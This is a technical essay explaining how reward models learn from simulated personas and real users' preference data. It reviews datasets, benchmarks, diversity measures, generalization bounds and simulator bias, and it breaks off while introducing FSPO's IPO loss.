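# Does more persona diversity in synthetic preference data help reward models generalize to real users?

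## How does a reward model learn from simulated users, and how is it tested on real ones?

A reward model scores responses to a prompt, and is meant to give higher scores to the ones people prefer. Chatbot developers use it in place of human judges. They can train the chatbot toward responses that score well, or have it generate several responses and show the user the one with the highest score. Either way, users see more of the responses that the reward model scores highly, so it matters a good deal whose preferences it was trained on.

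People want different things from a chatbot. Some differences are matters of taste, such as length, tone and formatting, and others concern religion, politics or family, where no single answer would suit everybody. Training a reward model to reflect these differences requires real pluralistic feedback, meaning preferences from many identified people who differ in background and in what they prefer. Collecting this feedback takes money and effort, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, gave as a reason why researchers simulate people with language models instead. A researcher writes or obtains a persona, a description of a person that can range from a few demographic traits to a long life story, and prompts a language model to choose between responses as that person would. A model prompted this way is a simulated user, and one language model can play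 thousands of them.

Whether more simulated users, or more varied ones, help a reward model predict real people better depends first on how the model learns from disagreement. That learning follows a single formula.

### From choices to scores

Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label marking the one that a given person or simulated user prefers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which someone writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." One response offers comfort through the person's faith, while the other is secular and mentions that healing takes time. A user who picks the religious response produces one preference pair.

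The label contains only an order, and the reward model has to output numbers. The usual bridge is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, write it as follows, where r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

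The function σ converts the difference between two scores into a probability. Say the reward model scores the religious response at 1.8 and the secular one at 0.8. The difference is 1.0, and σ(1.0) is about 0.73, so the predicted probability that the user picks the religious response is about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a score is meaningful only relative to another score for the same prompt.

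Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the observed choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the loss

L = − Σ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

with the sum running over all preference pairs. In the example, a user who picks the religious response adds 0.31 to the loss, and a user who picks the secular one adds 1.31. Pairs that the model gets confidently wrong therefore have the most influence on the next adjustment, and pairs that it already gets confidently right have almost none.

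### Two users who want opposite answers

Now put the same two responses in front of two people, one religious and one not, who choose accordingly. A pooled reward model trains on everyone's preferences together and gives the same score whoever is asking. Call d the score of the religious response minus the score of the secular one. The two users together contribute

− log σ(d) − log σ(−d)

to the loss. With d = 1 this comes to 1.63, and with d = −1 it comes to 1.63 again. The minimum, 1.39, lies at d = 0. So the model ends up scoring the two responses equally, which is no help to either person.

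Add a third user who sides with the religious one, and the minimum moves to σ(d) = 2/3, or d ≈ 0.69. In general the best that a pooled model can do on a contested pair is to match the share of users on each side. It has then learned the vote count correctly, and it will still rank the religious response first for the secular user every single time. More votes from the same population only make the count more precise. (There is one loophole. If the prompt itself gives the person away, say by mentioning a parish priest, a pooled model can pick up on that.)

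A user-conditioned reward model gets out of this by taking in information about the user as well, such as a few past choices, and scoring for that user. Now d can be positive for one person and negative for the other, and both terms of the loss can shrink. Cai and colleagues sort the existing methods by where the information about the user enters. Some methods add it to the model's input, as a persona description, a list of earlier choices or a learned numerical summary of the user. Others give every user some parameters of their own. Their own method, Meta Reward Modeling, computes

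r_i(x, y) = w_i1 · φ_1(x, y) + … + w_iK · φ_K(x, y)

where all users share the base scoring functions φ and each user i has a private set of weights w. Two base functions were enough in their experiments. The training procedure looks for starting weights from which a single small adjustment, on a handful of a new user's choices, gets close to that user's preferences.

A reward model conditioned on the user has to infer who is asking, usually from very little information. Simulated users are attractive largely because they can provide more of it, since a persona can label a hundred pairs where a volunteer would tire after ten.

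### Making the data: the PERSONA testbed

To train a reward model on simulated users, a developer writes personas, chooses prompts, generates responses, has each simulated user label pairs of responses, and trains the model with the loss above. *PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) describes every step before training in some detail and presents the resulting testbed of 1,586 personas, 3,868 prompts and 317,200 preference pairs.

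The team based its personas on profiles sampled from the microdata of the American Community Survey, US Census Bureau files that hold individual people's survey answers. Ordinary census tables give totals but show little about how traits combine, so drawing age and income from them separately would eventually produce implausible profiles, such as a child with an executive's salary. The team then prompted OpenAI's GPT-4 to remove profiles that still contradicted themselves, which eliminated about 8.5%. To add traits the census doesn't record, they drew Big Five personality scores from the published frequencies of a psychological inventory and took core values, quirks and mannerisms from a hand-curated list. GPT-4 filled in open-ended details such as lifestyle.

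The census records keep the personas' demographics close to those of the US population. No comparable data does this for their values, which arguably matter most for predicting preferences.

The prompts came from PRISM, a collection of real conversations that also serves as the main test set in this field. Castricato and colleagues dropped prompts without a question mark, prompts under five words, and prompts that GPT-4 classified as unlikely to divide opinion, which left 3,868 of 8,011. They assigned prompts to personas at random to prevent a model from learning to infer the persona from the topic and give the view associated with that persona. A model might learn to do this from real users' data, because real people choose their own topics.

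The usual way to produce a pair of responses is to sample two from a language model and let the simulated user choose. The team doubted that this would work because developers had already tuned all the strong models on human feedback, so two samples might well express the same mainstream view in different words. Instead, GPT-4 first answered the prompt without a persona, then rewrote the answer to fit the persona. The team assumed that the persona would prefer the rewritten answer. When GPT-4 judged the pairs while playing the persona, it picked the rewritten answer 96% of the time.

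That nearly determines the labels in advance. Every pair sets a generic answer against a tailored one, so a reward model could do well by learning what tailored answers have in common, regardless of whom they suit. Labels would be harder to predict, and probably more informative, if a simulated user chose between two answers that GPT-4 had tailored to two *other* people. GPT-4 also writes both answers and simulates every user who judges them, so researchers have reason to worry about simulator bias, the error that all simulated users share because the same language model plays them. This is a different problem from having too few personas.

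Each persona has 200 pairs: 100 for training, 50 for testing on prompts from the training pool, and 50 for testing on prompts outside it.

Castricato and colleagues did check their simulated users against people. They recruited 80 participants, gave each of them one of 20 personas, and had them make ten choices as that person would. Four participants worked on each persona, and the majority of three of them counted as the human answer. The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that chance alone would produce. GPT-4's kappa with the participants mostly fell between 0.6 and 0.8, a range that statisticians conventionally call substantial. (Elsewhere in the same paper, Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large come out closer to the participants than GPT-4 does.)

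But the participants were imitating the personas too. A high kappa here means that people and language models draw similar conclusions from the same character sketch, stereotypes included. It isn't evidence of how an actual retired nurse from Ohio would choose. That requires data from real people choosing on their own behalf, which is how FSPO, a 2025 method that trains models on synthetic users, was tested.

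### Real people to test against

Kirk and colleagues collected PRISM in late 2023. They recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through the crowdwork platform Prolific. The participants included samples from the UK and the US that roughly match the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Participants first filled in a survey on their background, their values and what they wanted from an AI system. Then they held up to six conversations with chatbots: two on anything they liked, two on a topic related to their values, and two on a topic people in their community would argue about.

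Each conversation's opening prompt went to up to four models from a pool of 21. The participant rated each response by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software stored the position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid it so that participants would not anchor on their earlier ratings. The highest-rated model continued the conversation, now giving two responses per turn, which the participant rated the same way. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses.

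Sliders record how strongly someone feels, and their ratings can later be converted into preference pairs by treating the higher-rated response as the preferred one. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that sliders take more thought than a simple choice, which adds noise, and that two people may mean different things by the same score. Pairing only ratings from the same person avoids the second problem. The sample still leans white, Western and educated.

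PRISM supports the two-user calculation. In its US sample, the most popular model had at most a 45% chance of getting the top rating when it appeared with three others, so even the best single choice for everyone left most people preferring something else.

PRISM is awkward for studying disagreement, though, because participants wrote their own prompts, so a given set of responses normally has only one judge. When two participants seem to have different preferences, they have usually also read different responses. Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta built a dataset called Community Alignment partly to fix this. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, about two thirds of them in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how the votes on those prompts split and who voted each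 way. The median annotator took part in 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM, which gives a user-conditioned model more data about a typical user.

Community Alignment also stands out for how the team produced the responses. Zhang and colleagues had surveyed 15,000 people across the same five countries and found that their preferences varied widely between traditional and secular values, and between security and self-expression. The English answers of 21 language models were almost all secular and self-expressive, and matched only 41% of the human preference scores. In most cases, four answers drawn at random from a model included no traditional answer.

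They then tested how this affects training. A GPT-4o judge compared responses to the PRISM prompts, always preferring whichever leaned toward one chosen value, and they trained Llama models on its choices. With the original PRISM responses, the fine-tuned models beat their starting versions about half the time. With responses that a single model had generated four at a time, when told to represent diverse values, they won roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. The same judge labelled the data and scored the results, so the experiment measures the effect of the responses, not how well the models match real people's preferences. The result still applies directly to simulated users, because persona spread, the degree to which personas differ in the preferences they express, cannot show up in the labels if both responses in a pair say much the same thing.

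In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) built PersonalRewardBench, a benchmark for user-conditioned reward models. It has 723 users from PRISM and 131 from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots. They converted PRISM's slider ratings into pairs and dropped pairs with a difference of less than 10%. They then kept only users with at least five pairs, queries that GPT-4o-mini rated as ones where personalization could matter, and pairs where five language-model judges disagreed strongly about which response was better. This left 16,705 pairs from PRISM and 1,338 from Chatbot Arena, with medians of 22 and 7 pairs per user. Because the filters deliberately favor contested pairs, accuracies on the benchmark can't be compared directly with accuracies on the whole of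 PRISM.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, April 2026) is a different benchmark with almost the same name. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both responses in each pair, one to satisfy a list of a user's requirements and the other to avoid satisfying them. No real user chose between the two. The best reward model scores 75.94% in its best topic area without any information about the user, which suggests that part of what separates the pairs is not personal.

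### What the accuracies mean

The standard measure on all these datasets is pairwise accuracy, the fraction of test pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response the user preferred. Random guessing scores 50%. Cai and colleagues compute this fraction for each user separately, then average over users so that those with many test pairs do not dominate the result.

The meaning of a test score depends on which pairs the researcher holds out. A test on held-out pairs measures how well a model that has trained on some of a user's choices predicts that user's other choices. In a test on held-out users, the model has never trained on the person, and a user-conditioned model gets only a few of that person's choices to adapt to before the test. Cai and colleagues measure both. They set aside half of the users as unseen, split every user's data into training and test halves,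 and repeat the procedure with 20 random splits. Ryan and colleagues divide PersonalRewardBench by user, with 378 of the 723 PRISM users in the test group. Testing on held-out users is the relevant test for synthetic data, because a model trained purely on personas has never trained on any real person.

On PRISM, personalized methods are at best slightly more accurate than a pooled model. Among 1,287 users, Cai and colleagues report 64.4% accuracy for a pooled model, 61.5% to 64.4% for the strongest versions of five earlier personalized methods, and 65.3% for their own method. Part of their 0.9-point gain over the pooled model seems to come from a newer underlying reward model, since their method gets 64.9% with the older one that most of the competing methods used. Accuracy is nearly the same for seen and unseen users.

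*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does better on the filtered PRISM users of PersonalRewardBench. Its model first writes a persona and a set of scoring criteria from the user's past choices, then scores the responses. With 8 billion parameters, it reaches 65.32% accuracy, against 63.27% for a pooled model of the same size. Averaging 16 such scorings with 8 more that draw on the choices of similar users raises accuracy to 68.06%. Scoring from similar users' choices alone lowers it to 57.65%, so those choices help only as a supplement to the user's own.

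| Test data | Study | Pooled | Best user-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, 1,287 users | Cai and colleagues | 64.4% | 65.3% |
| PersonalRewardBench (PRISM users), 8B models | Ryan and colleagues | 64.3% | 63.1% |
| PersonalRewardBench (PRISM users), 8B models | Zhang and colleagues (P-GenRM) | 63.3% | 65.3%; 68.1% with repeated scoring |

The two pooled models' scores on PersonalRewardBench differ by a full point, although both teams followed the same recipe. Cai and colleagues gained about that much over their pooled model, so a one-point difference between papers is weak evidence that one method is better. Differences within one paper, measured over repeated runs, are more reliable.

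The pooled models in that benchmark also have the advantage of more training data. Ryan and colleagues trained theirs on the unfiltered data, including everything from the test users except the pairs being tested. The earlier personalized methods could not use all of this data because they needed several past choices per user. The extra data may explain some of the pooled model's lead over these methods, which score between 54% and 58% at this size.

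It is hard to say how far accuracy could rise above 65% or 68%. Some of the remaining errors must come from noise in the ratings, but PRISM did not have people rate the same response twice, which would have allowed an estimate of that noise. Accuracy also varies widely between users. Cai and colleagues found an accuracy of about 38%, worse than a coin toss, for the tenth of users their method served worst. With only about three test conversations per person, a few users would score that low by chance, but these are also the people whom a larger set of simulated users would have to serve better.

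## When does an added persona teach a reward model something new?

Suppose a developer with 100 personas writes 900 more, raising the persona count (the number of distinct personas that label the training data) to 1,000. What the reward model gains depends on which answers the new personas choose. If all 1,000 pick the same gentle, medium-length answer for the grieving user, persona spread is still close to zero, however different their life stories are. If half of the new ones prefer bullet points, the spread goes up. Coverage, which is whether the simulated users include the preferences that real users hold, can still have gaps. Some real users want a blunt two-line reply, and if no persona ever picks one, the model has no examples of that preference.

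The number of personas is easy to report, but their spread takes some work to measure, and different measures can give very different results for the same set.

### Measuring spread

The easiest method is to compare the persona descriptions. A language model turns each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and the researcher computes the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. A cosine of 1 means they point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. Low similarity shows that the descriptions read differently, but they may differ in details such as hometowns and hobbies, which don't affect which answer about tax law someone prefers. Two descriptions that differ in a single word, such as "vegan", can also lead to opposite choices on some prompts.

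Artificial users can have different preference weights and still give nearly the same labels. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, where they defined each user by positive and negative weights on concepts that describe a response. To avoid near-duplicates, they rejected any candidate whose preferences pointed in almost the same direction as an existing user's. But the concepts differ in scale by up to a factor of five, and when the team compared users without accounting for this, they accepted pairs whose labels came from directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.95. They therefore compared the directions that generate the labels instead.

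Another option is to have two simulated users judge the same pairs and count how often they choose differently. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, measured disagreement this way for rule-based raters, each of whom likes or dislikes each of 13 features of a response, such as its length or its share of adverbs. A rater likes each feature with probability p. At p = 0.5, two raters disagree on about half of the pairs. As p approaches 1, disagreement approaches zero because the raters all like the same features.

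Disagreement between labels is much closer to what matters, but a single average hides a lot. All of these populations have an average disagreement of 50%:

- 1,000 users who toss a coin for every pair
- 1,000 users in two equal camps that take opposite sides on everything
- 1,000 users who each have their own independent tastes

A reward model can learn nothing from the coin tossers, who could be identified by asking users the same question twice. The two camps contain only two preference patterns, so after one user from each camp, the other 998 add nothing new. Only the last group becomes more informative as it grows. Low disagreement can also mislead, because the responses in each pair may have been too similar to divide users, as Zhang, Milli and colleagues found for answers drawn from a single language model.

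Effective rank separates two camps from many independent tastes. A reward model represents each response as an embedding, and it can represent a user's preferences as a direction in the same space, the one along which responses get better for that user. Put the directions of all users into a matrix and compute its singular values s₁, s₂, …, which measure how much of the matrix lies along each of a set of perpendicular axes. Then

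share_i = s_i / (s₁ + s₂ + …), effective rank = exp( − Σ share_i · ln share_i )

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If their shares of the total are instead 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the effective rank is about 2.6, because most of the variation lies on one axis.

Eldagla and colleagues computed an effective rank of 3.48 for a library of eleven concepts, including helpfulness, safety, formatting and creativity. Five concepts related to quality had an effective rank of only 1.54, and the directions for "safety" and "values" had a cosine of 0.98. So for this reward model, a persona who cares about safety is nearly the same as one who cares about values. The team then removed some of the overlapping concepts and added six stylistic ones, which gave them twelve concepts with an effective rank of 5.19. They built their users from the ten most independent.

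Effective rank ignores sign, so two groups that want opposite things lie on a single axis and have an effective rank of 1, although a reward model needs to learn about both. Effective rank also depends on the embedding, and it counts an axis whether or not any real user cares about it. Researchers can compute all of these measures without data from real people, so none of them can detect a gap in coverage.

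### Why all users should judge the same responses

Variation in the labels still doesn't guarantee that the model must learn anything about people. In the PERSONA testbed, for example, a reward model could do well just by recognizing tailored answers. Eldagla and colleagues point out that a similar shortcut exists whenever each persona gets its own set of responses. No two personas then judge the same pair, so one global direction can predict the choices by detecting which persona a response was written for. Adding personas only trains the model further on the same shortcut.

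To address this, the team had all 60 artificial users judge pairs from one shared pool of responses. For each of 60 prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 20 responses, one at the high end and one at the low end of each of the ten concepts. This gave 1,200 responses and 14,400 preference pairs. A formula, rather than a language model, computed each user's choice from the user's weights and each response's position on each concept. The team dropped pairs on which the user was nearly indifferent. They also held out whole prompts for testing, because a model could otherwise memorize which responses usually win in training.

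On 37% of the distinct pairs, at least one user preferred A and another preferred B. An existing reward model predicted 48.0% of held-out choices, and the best single direction for all users predicted 52.2%, barely better than guessing. A direction fitted to the user's own choices predicted 91.1%. Using another user's direction lowered accuracy by about 40 points on average over four runs. The spread in this data is useful because knowing who is asking makes predictions much more accurate.

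Still, these 60 users may be less varied than ten concepts would suggest. The team's method, Reward Basis Decomposition, computes each user's weights by adding a private adjustment to a shared set, and the resulting weights can be positive or negative. With just one axis, it predicted 89% of held-out choices, and accuracy stopped improving at four axes. Most of the users seem to fall toward one end or the other of a single axis.

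Eldagla and colleagues then varied how far apart the users had to be, keeping the responses fixed and drawing a new set of users at each level. They measured how often the direction learned for a user was closer to that user's true direction than to anyone else's. An earlier method, LoRe, improved steadily as separation increased. Reward Basis Decomposition did best at intermediate separation and beat LoRe by an average of 16 percentage points over the 12 paired runs, though for roughly half of the users the learned direction was still closer to another user's true direction. The number of users fell as the required separation rose, down to 11, because fewer candidates qualified. Reward Basis Decomposition's drop at high separation could therefore come from having too few users to learn the shared axes from, and with 11 users the results vary too much to be sure there was a drop.

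The same method had almost no benefit on data from real people. On Community Alignment, with 200 users and a median of 225 pairs each, removing the private adjustments changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. For new users, adapting to five of their choices was slightly worse than using the shared direction alone. There was no reliable benefit on PRISM either. PRISM might have too few choices per user for any method to find a pattern, so the team tested this by adding an artificial preference to PRISM's own embeddings, with two groups of users who wanted opposite things. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so a strong difference between users would have shown up. The method might still miss a weaker difference, or one that this reward model's frozen embeddings don't represent. Cai and colleagues did find a small benefit from personalization on PRISM with a different method.

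I take this as a warning against maximizing spread for its own sake, because artificial users can easily differ from each other far more than real users measurably do.

### The case for variety

Robotics has the best-known precedent for training on deliberately varied simulations. A controller trained in a simulator often fails on the physical robot because the simulated friction, weight or lighting is slightly wrong. Since about 2017, roboticists have addressed this with domain randomization, which varies these quantities at random across many simulated worlds, including unrealistic ones, so that the real world falls within the range the controller can handle. By the same reasoning, no persona has to match a real person exactly as long as the personas together cover the range of real people.

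The comparison with friction is imperfect in two ways. First, an engineer can widen the range of friction values until it almost certainly includes the true one, but nobody has a complete list of the ways in which people's tastes vary. Second, one grip may work at every level of friction, but no single ranking of the religious and the secular answer is right for both users. Adding personas who disagree in this way can therefore help a reward model that adapts to each user much more than one that pools everyone's preferences.

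In meta-learning, a model trains on many tasks, each with a few examples, so that it gets good at learning new tasks. If each user is a task and their past choices are the examples, the number of users plays the role that the number of examples plays in ordinary learning, where a model generalizes to new examples of the same task. Ten thousand judgments from five personas would then give the model only five data points for learning to generalize to new users.

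Experiments on in-context learning show what happens when there are too few tasks. In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input, without changing its parameters. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied it in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, using small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. Each task was a hidden list w of eight numbers. The transformer saw up to 16 examples of inputs x and noisy outputs y = w · x + noise, and had to predict the output for each new input. The researchers varied the number of distinct tasks while keeping the total amount of training data fixed.

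A transformer can solve this in two ways. It can memorize the training tasks and, given some examples, answer with a weighted average of the tasks that fit them best. Or it can work out w directly from the examples, which also works on tasks it has never seen. Similarly, a reward model could match a new user to the most similar personas, or infer the user's preferences from their choices.

With up to about 64 tasks, the transformers memorized them and did poorly on new ones. With more tasks, they moved gradually toward the general solution. Adding more examples of the same tasks pushed the model toward memorizing and made it worse on new tasks when the number of tasks was below a threshold, somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768, but made it better on new tasks above that threshold. If this carries over to personas, extra judgments from a small cast can do harm, while extra judgments from a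 large cast help.

In later theory, a model learns the general solution first if the number of tasks is above a threshold. According to *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), this is because memorizing takes longer the more tasks there are, while the circuit for the general solution forms in about the same time regardless. Above a second, higher threshold, the model probably lacks the capacity to store all the tasks. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) finds the same order in a simplified model of text when diversity is high enough, but there a specialized solution eventually replaces the general one, and takes longer to do so as diversity increases. If reward models behave like this, a developer with few personas could get some of the benefit of more personas by stopping training early.

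The figure of 16,384 does not carry over to personas. Raventós and colleagues found that the threshold grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions in which tasks vary. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold (between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks), and penalizing large parameters lowered it further. Training also had to teach their transformers how to learn from examples. Many user-conditioned reward models have this ability built in. They learn some shared scoring functions and then fit a few weights per user by a standard procedure, so they should need far fewer users.

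More important for personas, the training tasks in that experiment came from the same distribution as the test tasks, so they fully covered the test tasks by design. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) dropped this assumption in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* They represented each task as a direction in ten-dimensional space and drew training tasks only from a cap around one pole of the sphere of possible directions. Tasks from a narrow cap resemble each other, however many there are. When the cap reached less than about 120° from the pole, the model did well inside it and increasingly badly outside. With wider caps, the model did about equally well everywhere, including at the opposite pole, which was up to 60° from any training task.

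The model generalized to the whole space once the cap reached 120°, but in ten dimensions a cap that size already contains about 94% of all directions (by my calculation), so the extrapolation is less impressive than the angle suggests. With noise in the outputs, the transition moved to about 135°.

Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 models, varying the cap width and the number of tasks (from 4 to 2,048). Some models memorized their training tasks, some generalized only within the cap, and some generalized to the whole sphere. The outcome depended on both the number of tasks and the cap width. Training on many similar tasks helps a model generalize only to new tasks of the same sort, which for a reward model would mean new simulated users. Accuracy on held-out personas can therefore be excellent even when accuracy on real people does not improve.

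*Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (2024) shows that adding training tasks doesn't necessarily help a model generalize if they are all of the same kind. Models trained on up to a million linear tasks, far above the threshold Raventós and colleagues reported, did no better on quadratic functions or small neural networks than models trained on fewer linear tasks.

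More variety can also make a model less accurate when it has few examples to learn from. With few examples, the models that Goddard and colleagues trained on narrow caps beat the standard general-purpose method on tasks within the cap, because their training had already narrowed the range of likely tasks. A reward model likewise has only a handful of choices from each new PRISM user. If most real users are fairly alike, a model trained on similarly alike personas will predict their choices better than one trained on extremely varied personas.

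### More raters, or more judgments from each?

A developer with a fixed budget of judgments has to decide how many personas to spread them over. Barreto and colleagues derived a bound that speaks to this. Let m raters each judge n pairs. For a given reward model, compare its average loss on this data with its average loss over the whole population that the raters come from. With probability at least 1 − δ, the two differ by no more than

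(1/3m) · [ g + √( g² + 18·g·m·(A/n + B) ) ], with g = ln(2/δ)

Here A is the variance of the loss between judgments by the same rater, averaged over raters, and B is the variance between raters in their average loss. Only A is divided by n. More judgments per rater give a more accurate picture of those particular raters, and do nothing about the chance that they are an unusual group. With illustrative values of A = 0.04, B = 0.01 and 95% confidence, on a loss scaled to run from 0 to 1, the bound comes to:

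| Raters | Judgments per rater | Bound on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 100 | unlimited | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |

With 100 raters giving 100 judgments each, even infinitely many more judgments per rater would barely lower the bound. Spreading the same 10,000 judgments across 1,000 raters lowers it by almost three quarters. For a fixed number of judgments, the bound is lowest when each rater gives only one.

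One judgment per persona would be a bad recipe for a user-conditioned model, though. To practice adapting, the model needs some of a user's choices to adapt to and at least one more to test the result. The analysis of another method, in Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), *PAL*, keeps these two needs apart. PAL learns K prototypes, or typical users, and describes every real user as a weighted mixture of them. For a simplified, linear version, the expected excess loss on users outside the training data is at most of the order of

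√( (D² + D·K²) / N ) + √( K / m )

where D is the size of the embedding, N the number of training users and m the number of comparisons that each user answers. Adding training users shrinks the term with N, which reflects how well the shared parts of the model suit new people. It has no effect on √(K/m), which reflects how well m answers pin down one person's mixture. Even an unlimited supply of personas leaves the problem of working out who the user is.

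Barreto and colleagues tested their own model on 500 held-out rule-based users after training on 20 to 100 raters, and accuracy rose with the number of raters. They kept the number of judgments per rater constant, so the model with 100 raters also trained on five times as many judgments as the one with 20, and part of the gain may come from the extra data. With 60 raters and ten choices from each new user, their model reached 70.5% accuracy, against 62.6% for a pooled model. Fitting separate weights for each new user on the features the pooled model had learned raised its accuracy to only 62.9%. So training has to use information about which rater gave which label. A developer who pools the labels of 1,000 personas and discards their identities loses much of the benefit of having them.

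In these tests, raters and held-out users came from the same population. In another test, Barreto and colleagues fixed p at 0.65 for the users and varied it for the raters. Accuracy fell when the two values differed, and it fell much more for the pooled model, which averages over everyone, than for the model that adapts. The pooled model lost more accuracy as the raters' p approached 0.5, where they disagree most. Extra disagreement among raters that real users don't share therefore hurt the pooled model most.

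### When simulated users share their errors

The bounds above also assume raters are drawn independently from the population. Simulated users are not, because the same language model plays them all and tends to make the same mistakes in each role.

Suppose that N simulated users each estimate something about real people, say how strongly they prefer the religious answer. Each estimate has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two users have correlation r. One can think of every error as a shared part, with variance r·σ², plus a private part, with variance (1 − r)·σ². Averaging over the users cancels the private parts and leaves the shared part untouched:

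variance of the average error = σ² · ( r + (1 − r)/N )

N independent users would have an average error with variance σ²/N. Setting the two equal shows how many independent users the N correlated ones are worth:

effective number = N / ( 1 + (N − 1)·r )

Survey statisticians use the same formula when they interview several people from one village. At r = 0.2, 10 personas are worth 3.6 independent ones, 100 are worth 4.8, and 1,000 are worth 4.98. No number exceeds 1/r = 5. Cutting r from 0.2 to 0.1 makes the same 100 personas worth 9.2, a far larger gain than multiplying their number by ten. (The 0.2 is an example and not a measurement.)

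Eldagla and colleagues documented an error of this shared kind. They had two language models write contrasting responses for six concepts, using identical prompts, and computed a direction for each concept from each model's text. The two models' directions had an average cosine of 0.67, but for "repetition" it was −0.25, meaning the directions were nearly unrelated and slightly opposed. Directions computed from separate halves of one model's text agreed at 0.85 or higher. More text from either model would have produced a more precise estimate of that model's own direction for repetition. Using several language models to play the personas should lower r to the extent that their errors differ.

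This formula describes averages, so it applies mainly to pooled reward models, which learn what share of users prefers each response. Suppose two thirds of real users prefer the religious answer, but a shared error makes the simulated users split evenly. The pooled model will then score the two answers equally, and using 10,000 personas will only give it a more precise estimate of the even split.

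A user-conditioned reward model does not depend on the average in the same way, because it has to learn how people's preferences differ. For this, the number of distinct preference patterns in the training data matters more than the number of personas. Forty personas with 40 patterns are more useful than 1,000 personas with eight. An error that shifts all personas equally toward the secular answer may do limited damage, because a few of a user's real choices can show how religious or secular that user's preferences are. But if the language model plays religious and secular people almost identically, the reward model never learns that their preferences differ.

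### Which errors a larger count reduces

These strands fit into one piece of bookkeeping. Take a trained reward model and define four versions of its average loss:

- L_N, on the N personas in the training data
- L_sim, on all the personas that the same procedure could ever produce
- L_match, on real people who fit those persona descriptions, choosing for themselves
- L_real, on the people who will actually use the chatbot

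Then, simply by adding and subtracting,

L_real − L_N = (L_sim − L_N) + (L_match − L_sim) + (L_real − L_match)

L_sim − L_N is the error from having too few personas. It shrinks as the number of personas, N, grows. The bound from Barreto and colleagues describes how fast, provided that "the population" means the population of possible personas. Under this bound, quadrupling N roughly halves the error once N is large.

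L_match − L_sim is simulator bias, the harm caused by personas that choose differently from the people they describe. It doesn't depend on the number of personas, N, so adding a thousand more simulated by the same language model would not change it.

L_real − L_match is the error from a mix of personas that differs from the mix of users, including from preferences the personas don't cover. Adding personas reduces this error only when a preference is missing because the set is too small. If the procedure produces a certain preference in 1% of personas, a set of 100 has a 37% chance of missing it, and a set of 500 has less than a 1% chance. If the procedure never produces the preference, adding personas won't help, and the developer has to change how they write the personas, which model plays them or which responses the personas see.

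How much coverage a reward model needs depends on how it represents users. PAL represents each user as a mixture of prototypes, with nonnegative weights that sum to one, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it will not generalize to users outside the range of such mixtures. If every prototype has at least a slight preference for long answers, no mixture can represent a user who dislikes them. LoRe restricts its weights in the same way. With a single axis, it scored 51% on the 60 artificial users, while Reward Basis Decomposition, which allows negative weights, scored 89%. A model that allows negative weights can represent someone who hates long answers after seeing only people who like them to different degrees, because the differences between those people are enough to reveal the axis.

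## Do models trained on many simulated users work for real people?

The most direct way to test whether simulator bias spoils the result is to train a model on simulated users and then ask real people which answers they prefer. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu et al., 2025; published at ICLR 2026) did this with 1,500 personas and 50 real people, in what the team believes was the first such study of personalized answers to open-ended questions. The people chose the personalized answer over an unpersonalized one about 70% of the time. This is encouraging for synthetic data in general, but whether it also supports using *diverse* personas depends on how the team built the data and which answers the 50 people compared.

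### Learning a stranger's taste from eight choices

Each training example in few-shot preference optimization (FSPO) puts a few of one simulated user's earlier choices into the model's input, followed by a new question with two possible responses. Suppose the earlier choices show that the user would rather take the kids to a museum than go on a bar crawl, and the new question is how to spend five days in Mexico. One response recommends the family-friendly Riviera Maya, and the other recommends Cancún for its nightlife. Training makes the Riviera Maya response more likely and the Cancún response less likely when those earlier choices are in the input. The team drew a new random selection of earlier choices each time they returned to a user.

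FSPO has no separate reward model. The language model that writes the answers also scores them, as

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x, c) / π₀(y | x, c) )

where c stands for the user's earlier choices, π(y | x, c) is the probability that the model now gives to response y, π₀ is the same probability in a frozen copy from before preference training, and β is a constant. A response scores well if training has made it more likely. Since c is part of the input, the same response can score high for one user and low for another, which makes FSPO a user-conditioned reward model.

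The Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between two scores widens. Singh and colleagues mostly used a different loss, called IPO:

L = ( h − 1/(2β) )²

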